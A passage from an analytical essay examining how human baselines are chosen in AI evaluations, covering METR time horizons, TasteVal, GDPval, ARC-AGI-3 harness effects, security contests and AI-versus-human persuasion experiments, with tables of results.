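Failed attempts don't affect a task's length, because METR averages only the successful times. Kwa and colleagues excluded failures partly because they had too few attempts per task to estimate how success rises with time, and partly because many people seemed to fail for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of relevant expertise.

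Pay was another reason. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Someone who got stuck could often expect to earn more by making a quick guess or giving up, then moving on to another task.

Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the agents' horizons. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* shows how large the error could be. METR effectively stopped most attempts at eight hours. In the paper's example, one task takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another takes anywhere from 1 to 100. METR would see only the people who finished within eight hours, and would record a length of about 4 hours for both tasks. If everyone had finished, the geometric means would have been nearly 5 hours for the first task and about 38 for the second.

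*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the testers' failed attempts included, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This reanalysis treats a failure as evidence that the task is long. If testers gave up because another task paid better, their failures are weaker evidence of length, and the true correction is smaller.

The choice of average also makes the times shorter. According to the METR note, using the arithmetic mean would make the average times about 25% longer.

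Estimated times are harder to judge. METR based them partly on informal trial runs and partly on similar tasks that people had completed. No baseliner completed the HCAST contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours a playtester reported. The contributor and the playtester both earned more if that number was higher. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

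Yet when the contributor repeated the analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the trend hardly changed. A likely reason is that the models of the time never solved most of these tasks. If a model fails a task, its curve is almost the same whether the task counts as 10 hours or 18. Errors in the estimates matter more once models start to succeed on tasks of that length, as newer ones do. The METR note acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no human times, and that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025.

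The next table applies each change separately to a horizon of 12 hours. All but the last two rows use the results above or other findings from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The last two depend on a small test that compared contractors with people who knew the code.

| Change | Effect on the horizon | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Count failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer | 15.4 to 17.6 hours |
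| Use the arithmetic mean | About 25% longer | 15 hours |
| Assume human times are all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 5.2 to 27.6 hours |
| Use the time of someone 5 times faster | 5 times shorter | 2.4 hours |
| Use the time of someone 18 times faster | 18 times shorter | 40 minutes |

None of this affects the trend much. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that lengthens all tasks equally raises every model's horizon by the same proportion. An error that grows with task length would be an exception. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data.

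### The latest horizons

METR began using a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Metavert read the values below from its data file on 6 October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
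| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The intervals are wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge these models. When Claude Opus 4.5's interval on the older tasks ran from under 2 hours to over 20, it was unclear, according to the METR note, whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is far beyond what the tasks can measure. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

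The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to the larger set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. These shifts are as large as the effect of counting failed human attempts, but unlike that effect they steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. An AI system can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

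Part of the reason may be that people doing short tasks spend much of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that these activities took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. A difference of a few minutes between two such tasks may reflect longer instructions rather than a harder problem.

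Changing a task can make it slower for people but easier for an AI. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of research papers by giving the files meaningless names and making the request vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original wording had led o1 to search for a phrase that wasn't in the right file, and then it often guessed.

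METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes new tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour ceiling, but if their lengths are mostly estimates, as that description suggests, the top of the scale will depend even less on measured times from people who completed the tasks.

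The update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Contractors against the people who know the code

The 5-fold and 18-fold reductions come from a side experiment in the 2025 paper. METR took five real problems from one of its own code repositories and split one of them in two. It recorded how long the staff who maintain the code took to fix them. Outside contractors then tried some of the same problems, and maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. A score of 1 meant the fix was ready to use, 0.75 meant it was usable with small flaws, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

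Only four of the problems have times for both groups. The last two columns are calculated from those times.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 6 | 93 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 14 | 64 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 88 |

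Kwa and colleagues summarise the ratios as 5 to 18. They also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the problems and found that contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, while maintainers' times did not. Problem 11 required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed it in about 30 attempts. That result would be bizarre for a five-minute task, but it is much less surprising for one that took a contractor an hour and a half.

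Dividing a 12-hour horizon by 5 or 18 gives the 2.4 hours and 40 minutes in the earlier table. But the test can't justify that conversion in general. It covered only four problems, all from a single repository, and none took a maintainer more than 20 minutes. One contractor's fix wasn't good enough to use, so the time recorded for it is shorter than a finished fix would have taken. Another contractor worked on a slightly different version of one of the problems.

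The four results also fit a rule in which contractors need a roughly fixed amount of extra time, perhaps to learn their way around unfamiliar code. In each case the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer. Under that rule, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer nearly 11 hours, not 40 minutes. A long problem could have distinguished the two rules, and METR had one that took a maintainer almost four hours, but there is no contractor time for it.

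A check on another benchmark gives some support to the second rule. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, each with an estimate of how long it would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on four problems estimated at under 15 minutes, about eight times METR's midpoint of 3.9 minutes for that category. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the midpoint of 120. The advantage of knowing the code seems to shrink as the work gets longer, though six problems is also a small sample and the comparison is with estimates instead of measured times.

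The conversion also applies a result from one kind of task to another. METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, so nobody has the advantage on them that a maintainer has in a familiar codebase. An expert would probably still be faster than the contractors.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* draws a stronger conclusion from the experiment. It argues that most software work depends on familiarity with a project, so the low-context comparison measures the wrong thing, and that METR should build tasks with realistic context and give them to people who know that context. This is a good argument if the question is when AI will replace programmers, because an employer doesn't usually choose between an AI system and someone who has never seen the code.

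The contractors are a better match than the maintainers for comparing agency with persuasion. The human persuaders in the live chats did not know the people they were trying to persuade, much as the contractors did not know the code. A maintainer is more like the friend or family doctor whom those experiments left out. Comparing AI agents with maintainers but AI persuaders with strangers would replace the old mismatch with a new one.

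On a chart where horizons double every 131 days, even the full 18-fold reduction would equal only about a year and a half of progress, or a little over four doublings. A fivefold reduction would equal about ten months.

### Scoring the humans like the models

The horizon is expressed in human time, but it doesn't by itself show whether an agent does better or worse than a human. That comparison also requires a horizon for the humans. METR calculated one as if its baseliners were an AI model, by fitting a curve to their successes and failures and finding where it crossed 50%, which was at about 1.5 hours.

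Kwa and colleagues think this horizon is far too low. They expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, and a person with that much time should be able to do an eight-hour task about half the time. They blame many of the failures on the pay scheme, and on the same boredom, interruptions and gaps in expertise that had led them to exclude failed attempts when estimating task lengths.

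Epoch AI, a research institute, noted in its discussion of reliability that METR's baseliners succeeded at only about half of one-hour tasks, about the same success rate that critics might fault in AI. But it found METR's explanation for the human failures convincing enough to set the comparison aside, and still concluded that useful automation often needs success rates much higher than 50%.

METR's explanation is reasonable but treats humans and models differently. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by o1 and classed half of them as abandoning the task too early. Those attempts count against o1's horizon, whereas humans who gave up have no effect on the task lengths, and METR discounts them again when it interprets the human horizon. The two cases do differ, because the humans had a financial reason to leave and o1 did not, but some of the baseliners who gave up presumably couldn't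 have finished.

One advantage of a human horizon is that its ratio to an AI horizon doesn't depend on the scale of the human times. Doubling every human time would double both horizons and leave their ratio unchanged. Using arithmetic instead of geometric means, or correcting uniformly for failures, would also have little effect on the ratio.

| Assumed human horizon | o3 (about 110 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) |
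|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, as measured | 1.2 times the humans' | 8 times the humans' |
| 8 hours, as METR expected | 0.2 times the humans' | 1.5 times the humans' |

These ratios are rough because Opus 4.6's value comes from the newer task set and the human value from the older one. AI agents had already passed these professionals' measured horizon by 2025. Opus 4.6 had probably passed their expected horizon of eight hours by early 2026, although its interval extends down to 5.3 hours. The true comparison depends on how well the baseliners would have done with a good reason to persist, which nobody has measured.

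Either way, the result doesn't fit the idea that agents are generally worse than humans. But it applies to self-contained tasks that software can check, and METR says on its page that performance drops substantially under more holistic grading. The eight-hour figure also reflects how long METR was willing to pay people. A programmer can do work in a month that no eight-hour attempt would finish, so an agent that beats a person given one working day may not beat the same person given longer.

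### Why survey workers can't replace the contractors

Laypeople set the human baseline in persuasion experiments, but having them time METR's tasks as well would not resolve the mismatch, because a person who never finishes a task supplies no completion time.

Suppose 100 survey workers try to fix a bug that takes METR's contractors two hours. Ninety-seven give up, and three, who happen to program as a hobby, finish in 2.5, 3 and 3.6 hours. METR's method would ignore the 97 and record a lay time of three hours. That time would describe only the hobby programmers, who aren't laypeople at this task. If the same thing happened on every task, replacing professionals with laypeople would make an agent's horizon 50% longer, even though almost all the laypeople had failed.

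An analyst could count each failure as evidence that the task takes a layperson more than eight hours, but would still have to guess how much more. Most of the 97 would first need to learn to program, which might take months. The same agent could have a lay horizon of three hours or half a year, depending on a guess that the analyst can't check against the data.

Laypeople could probably finish many of the shortest tasks, such as looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, which takes about a minute. But those tasks no longer distinguish the models from one another. On the SWAA set, every model from GPT-4 onwards that Kwa and colleagues tested scored at least 97%.

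Persuasion experiments don't have this difficulty. An attempt that fails to persuade still produces a result, because a shift of zero in the persuadee's rating is included in the average. On agent tasks, the nearest equivalent is to count how many tasks each group completes instead of timing them, with each failure scored as zero.

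## Agents compared with professionals, students and the general public

Other agent benchmarks have used human baselines ranging from machine-learning researchers working in their own field to members of the public who spent 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco.

The agent benchmarks differ in both the people tested and the tasks. In the persuasion experiments, the task stayed the same when champion debaters replaced survey workers. In the agent benchmarks, researchers designed experiments and the public played puzzle games, but nobody asked the researchers to play the games. A difference between two of these benchmarks can therefore come from the people, the tasks or the scoring.

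If agents look weak mainly because evaluators compare them with experts, they should match ordinary people well before they match professionals. The results can still test this prediction.

### Researchers at their best

*TasteVal* has the most demanding human baseline of these papers. A person or an AI model gets a research problem, on a topic such as curating training data, and decides which experiments to run. In both cases, a separate AI model writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU) and 120 hours in total.

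The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares the GPU time two attempts needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When the two finish with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. The benchmark also scores the final result on a simpler scale, where a deliberately weak solution is 0 and the best expert's solution is 1.

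| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24–0.85) | 0.78 (0.49–1.14) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 (0.11–0.79) |

Opus 5.5 beat the experts on both measures. It needed less than half the GPU time, but its final result was only 14% better. GPT-6 Astra probably beat the experts on both measures too, but its intervals include a tie.

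The comparison favours the humans because it uses the best human attempt at each task but averages each model's score over six attempts. Three experts attempted each task on average, and if scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Opus 5.5 would presumably have a larger lead over a typical expert from the same group, though the benchmark's developers don't report that comparison.

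The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. Software sent back any experiment description that was too vague, which happened 5.6 times per human attempt, compared with 0.5 times per attempt by Opus 5.5. The humans' rejection rate fell by 69% between their first ten GPU hours and their last ten as they learned the system. But rejected descriptions used no GPU time, and no human ran out of the 120 hours; the median expert worked for 67 hours.

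The humans had an even larger advantage in spending. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including wages, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. The AI might have done even better with the same budget.

*TasteVal* tests only part of a researcher's job, because it supplies the problem and the scoring method. On four of the tasks, the developers repeated the test without telling the models how they would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this version and might have done worse on it too. The experts showed better judgement about noise. The strongest of them first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was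 real.

### Professionals and freelancers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with people doing their ordinary jobs. The researchers recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. Each had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The professionals turned pieces of their own past work into tasks, which took an average of seven hours to complete and in some cases several weeks.

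Other people from the same occupation then saw the request, compared unlabeled work by a human and an AI, and chose the better one. A single comparison took over an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, won or tied 47.6% of the time on a sample of 220 tasks.

That is slightly further from parity than it appears, because ties count in the AI's favour. If two equally good workers tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and "win or tie" 55%. Parity is therefore above 50%, by an amount that depends on how often graders call a tie.

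GDPval's human standard is high. The human worked on a task from their own field, often one drawn from their own job, and each task went through about five rounds of expert review. In their familiarity with the work, these people are closer to the maintainers who knew METR's code than to the contractors who had never seen it. The request also gave the AI all the context it needed, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request omitted some of it.

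Two human experts agreed on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time, so the grading is less certain than a score with one decimal place suggests. Removing the labels may not have hidden which work was the AI's, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

The 47.6% is also a year old. In *TasteVal*, the compute multiplier rose about 19-fold from Opus 4.5, which is newer than Opus 4.1, to Opus 5.5. *TasteVal* covers research tasks rather than the office tasks in GDPval, but it would be surprising if today's models still trailed professionals on GDPval. Newer scores aren't always comparable with the 47.6%, because evaluators may use an AI judge instead of professionals. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). The experts agreed with one another about as often, but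 with so few comparisons the judge's true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

The Remote Labor Index, a second benchmark of professional work, made AI look far worse than GDPval did. Mazeika and colleagues released the index in October 2025, the same month GDPval appeared. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the best agent at launch met this standard on only 2.5% of projects.

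Professionals set the standard in both studies, so the choice of comparison group can't explain most of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. The studies also used different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks came with full instructions and mostly ended in documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many of the freelance projects required video, animation, 3D models or architectural drawings, where one broken file could make the whole delivery useless. The 2.5% figure is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but the two results show that comparisons with professionals made at the same moment could find either near parity or almost total failure.

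### Students and question writers

OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, uses a less demanding human baseline. Xie and colleagues, who released it in 2024, tested computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks before. The students completed about 72% of the tasks, compared with about 12% for the best model at the time. The model's score is too old to show how well agents perform now.

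These students are not experts in the software or typical adults. A professional who uses a spreadsheet or image editor every day would probably do better, and many people would do much worse.

In BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, agents search the web for facts that are hard to find but easy to check. For the human baseline, the people who wrote the questions tried to answer each other's. They couldn't use AI assistants and could give up on a question after two hours, which they did for about 71% of the questions. OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered about 52% correctly at launch, well above the human rate.

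BrowseComp shows only that Deep Research could beat the question writers on questions they had deliberately chosen to be hard for people like themselves, not that it is better at web research in general. A low human score was part of the design, and a professional librarian or investigative journalist might have found far more of the answers.

### Ordinary people playing unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 takes its human baseline from the general public. It contains 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation created to test how well an agent learns. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys and sometimes click a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that education would help little.

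According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), 486 people took part in human tests of 414 candidate games. They came from a range of occupations, and the foundation did not select them for any skill. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. Each person had one attempt at each game they played, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a limit of 30 minutes.

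These testers are laypeople, like the survey workers in the persuasion experiments, but they worked under better conditions. Their basic pay works out at around $80 to $90 an hour, against £12 for the workers who tried to change strangers' minds online. They also sat in a supervised room, and the foundation excluded some who rushed through games without much effort. The 106 people recruited through Prolific for AI GameStore, another collection of games, are a closer match to the survey workers.

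*VISTA* (2026), which tests AI on both collections, uses different human reference groups for different tests. For AI GameStore, it uses the median of the Prolific workers. For Baby Vision, a set of visual puzzles, it uses the accuracy of 16 people who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize's main claim about people is that they can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This figure reflects how the foundation chose the games and is not an average person's score. About ten people tried each game, and it could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Otherwise, it went back to its designer for changes. The claim would therefore be true even if most people failed most games.

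ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists human results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players reached the end. The public games are also easier than the private ones on which ARC Prize ranks AI models, so the average tester probably did worse on the private games.

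Completion isn't what the benchmark scores, however. An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs:

score for a level = (human baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets a quarter of the marks for it. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels count as zero, and an agent can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline. A total of 63% could mean that an agent finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it played efficiently but failed some of the harder levels.

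The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person's count, but changed the rule because one player's lucky choice could make the standard unreasonably strict. The median still excludes everyone who got stuck. In the game that only two of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. METR's task lengths also come only from people who succeeded.

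A score of 100% thus means keeping pace with the successful players on every level, which is much better than the average tester did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because its models were doing badly at the time, but 48% fits well with a completion rate of 42%.

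The previous benchmark in the series, a set of static puzzles, had a similar gap between the scores of a group of people and an average individual. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 407 people solved 62% of the puzzle tests they attempted, including some that the designers later dropped. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the average individual a score of 60% and a panel of people 100%. The panel gets credit for a puzzle if enough of its members solve it, so no one person has to solve them all.

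### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

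The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with extra reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than its best result with the Standard harness.

Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score of 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7% instead. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

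The Standard harness is the right choice for ranking models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. It is less suited to comparing models with people, because human testers remember why they made their last move. When OpenAI examined Sol's poor results, it found that the harness in use at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its earliest moves too. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

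Burnell and colleagues favour testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, partly because people will use it that way. One drawback, they admit, is that the same model then seems more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent.

ARC Prize worries more about software made for these particular games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model stayed at 0% on another. A person who designs such a harness has already done some of the agent's thinking. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, whose features help with any long task. An agent that remembers its own reasoning also seems closer to a human tester's situation than one that has to reconstruct it from notes. The 99.9% score is therefore probably fairer for a comparison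 with people, although the 62.7% score is better for comparing models.

With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Because of this, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt described it as "effectively reaching human parity" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page. Parity here means matching the people who finished. With either harness, Astra probably outscored the average tester, since its 62.7% on the harder private games exceeds the average tester's estimated 48% on the easier public ones.

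Astra won, but its Standard run cost about $26,100 for 55 private games, or roughly $475 each, while a human attempt cost ARC Prize about $13 before bonuses. In *TasteVal*, an expert cost over 30 times as much as the best AI. Equal spending on humans and AI would therefore help the AI in *TasteVal* but hurt Astra.

### Did agents pass ordinary people first?

The table orders the main results by how specialised the people were, from most to least. The dates matter because the scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and BrowseComp are from 2025 and the others are from 2026.

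| Benchmark | Human baseline | AI result | AI against the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Best attempt by researchers in the field | Opus 5.5: multiplier of 2.30 (2026) | Ahead |
| GDPval | Finished work by professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Opus 4.1: 47.6% wins or ties (2025) | Slightly behind |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished work by freelancers | Best agent: 2.5% acceptable (2025) | Far behind |
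| BrowseComp | Question writers, who gave up on 71% | Deep Research: about 52% correct (2025) | Ahead |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Median of laypeople who finished each level (100%) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (2026) | Behind or about level |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Average layperson (about 48%, public games) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, private games (2026) | Probably ahead |

The prediction that agents would match laypeople first fails clearly on ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, though a member of the public might finish one of the games in eight minutes. The same model had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and in *TasteVal* it got 78% of the way from the weak solution to the best expert's result, so it could do a good part of a machine-learning researcher's work.

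The harness may be largely why the model scored only 0.50%, because the model had to choose every move without access to its earlier reasoning. But the pattern remained in July, after OpenAI had fixed the harness problems for its own model. GPT-5.6 Sol's final results in *TasteVal* were 92% as good as the best expert's, yet it still trailed the general public at learning new games. It scored 38.3% on the public games, about 10 points less than the average tester.

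Sol would have looked even better at research if *TasteVal* had compared it with laypeople instead of specialists, but that would not have changed its score in the games. The games involved no experts, so an unfair comparison with experts cannot explain Sol's weakness there. Something about the task was harder for the model than for people, and Astra had overcome that difficulty by September.

On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between Sol and humans depended heavily on how researchers combined the human results. Sol scored 38.3%, about 10 points below the average tester and nearly 62 points below the benchmark's human baseline, though both comparisons use the same volunteers and sessions. A reader who saw only the larger gap would think Sol did far worse than ordinary people, when many of those people also failed to finish the games.

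The choice of tasks can also bias a comparison, whichever group of people is tested. BrowseComp's writers looked for questions that people would find hard, and ARC-AGI-3's designers kept games that at least some people could finish. An agent with middling ability at both kinds of task would look superhuman on BrowseComp and worse than people on ARC-AGI-3.

The second premise of the mismatch argument, that many agent evaluations compare agents with specialists, is only partly true. It fits *TasteVal*, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. But OSWorld used students with some technical background and no special training in the tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore used people with no relevant training. Because ARC-AGI-3 already compares agents with laypeople, a specialist baseline can't explain why agents score below humans on it.

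### What most adults can do with a computer

Games without words suit laypeople unusually well because these games require no prior knowledge. Most tasks that people want agents to do involve several programs, a goal with conditions, and some idea of where to look. Many adults find such tasks difficult.

In the 2010s, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested how well adults could solve problems on a computer. The test was part of the first cycle of its Survey of Adult Skills, which used representative samples of the population. Only about one adult in twenty reached the highest level. One task at that level was to read requests for meeting rooms in several emails and enter them in a booking system. About a quarter of adults didn't attempt the computer problems because they had never used a computer, failed a simple check of mouse and keyboard skills, or preferred to answer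 on paper.

Computer skills may have changed since then, and the survey's tasks differ from OSWorld's, but it seems very unlikely that a representative sample of adults would match the 72% that computer science students scored. If evaluators compared agents with that sample, as they might under the proposal by Burnell and colleagues, agents would have reached "human level" on everyday computer tasks earlier than the students' score implies. Of the agency comparisons, this one best supports the mismatch argument. The human bar falls because OSWorld, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, requires skills that most people lack.

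Security contests come closest to the missing experiment, in which people of different ability would attempt the same agent task. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams earn points for each hidden string of text they find by breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, opened two such contests to AI teams in 2025. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one contest and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other.

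In each contest, the AI beat most of the human entrants but lost to some. The same results would make the AI far better than human if the baseline were the typical entrant, but worse if it were the winning team. The algorithm contests behind ALE-Bench gave a similar result, with o4-mini-high in the top 11.8%.

Contest rankings are biased by who signs up. Open events attract beginners who solve one or two puzzles and leave, and their low scores raise the AI's percentile. But even these beginners chose to spend their free time on computer security, so they don't represent the general public.

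## Average opinion shifts against pass-or-fail tasks, and short tasks against long ones

Persuasion experiments and agent evaluations would still differ in scoring and length even if the same people set both human baselines. A persuader gets credit for every point an opinion moves, while an agent usually gets none for a task it almost finished. The typical persuasion conversation lasted 10 to 14 minutes, while many agent tasks take a skilled person hours.

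### Persuasion with a pass mark

Hackenburg and colleagues report one result that works like a pass-or-fail score, the share of persuadees opposed to a stance before the conversation who ended up supporting it. This share was 48% among those who talked to an AI and 24% to 34% among those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. AI's lead was 16.5 percentage points (95% interval 12.9 to 20.1).

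The choice of humans still matters under this rule. If the 24% were for random laypeople and the 34% for coached debaters, the baseline share would be (34 − 24) ÷ (48 − 24), or about 42%. That is slightly below the 50% to 55% for the same debaters when measured by average shifts.

These percentages include opponents who would have changed sides anyway. Someone who starts just below the middle of the scale may drift across it after a non-political chat. Such drift adds about the same amount to the AI and human percentages, so it hardly affects AI's 16.5-point lead, but it makes the ratio between them look smaller. If 10% would have crossed regardless, excluding them would raise AI's advantage over a group at 24% from 2.0 times to 2.7 times, which is also its advantage over laypeople when measured by average shifts.

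A pass mark also hides how far people moved. If supporting a stance means a rating above 50, a persuadee who starts at 45 passes by moving six points, while one who starts at 5 can move 40 points and still fail. Looking only at opponents favours the AI. Its lead was 8.7 percentage points among persuadees at the 25th percentile of initial agreement but 3.7 at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

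Some persuasion experiments were pass-or-fail from the start. The experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded whether quiz takers chose the answer it argued for, and Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported a policy. In the donation experiment, the AI led the canvassers by 6.0 points if any gift counts as a pass. AI was ahead in all of these comparisons except Chen and colleagues' earliest ones, which used older models.

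Most people considering an agent would worry about a 48% success rate. Epoch AI argues that real-world tasks often require success rates of 95% or higher, and one of the main researchers behind METR's time horizon thinks some tasks need more than 98% before they are worth automating. No persuader, human or AI, came close to those rates with people who disagreed. A campaign can tolerate a 48% rate because a failed conversation usually does it little harm, whereas a company that pays only half its invoices correctly will soon get complaints from its suppliers.

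### Opinions months later

A stricter pass mark would require the new opinion to last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from their attitude experiments to rate the issues again. About 69% (2,782 people) did so, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

Among these people, AI's effect fell from 12.9 pp straight after the conversation to 1.9 pp (95% interval, 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp. AI's lead therefore fell from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (interval, 0.5 to 2.4).

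AI was still more persuasive than humans at the follow-up, but the effects were much smaller. No kind of persuader would have met a threshold of even a 5-point average shift after several months. AI's estimated lasting effect was nearly five times that of humans, but the human figure is so uncertain that the ratio means little. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they hadn't committed to its analysis in advance, though people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

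About four and a half months later, the researchers gave persuadees another £1 and the same choice, and detected no lasting effect on donations. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), and neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

Much of the loss may happen early. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot and a teacher's video each kept a little over half of their effect after five weeks. The chatbot's effect was no more durable than the video's.

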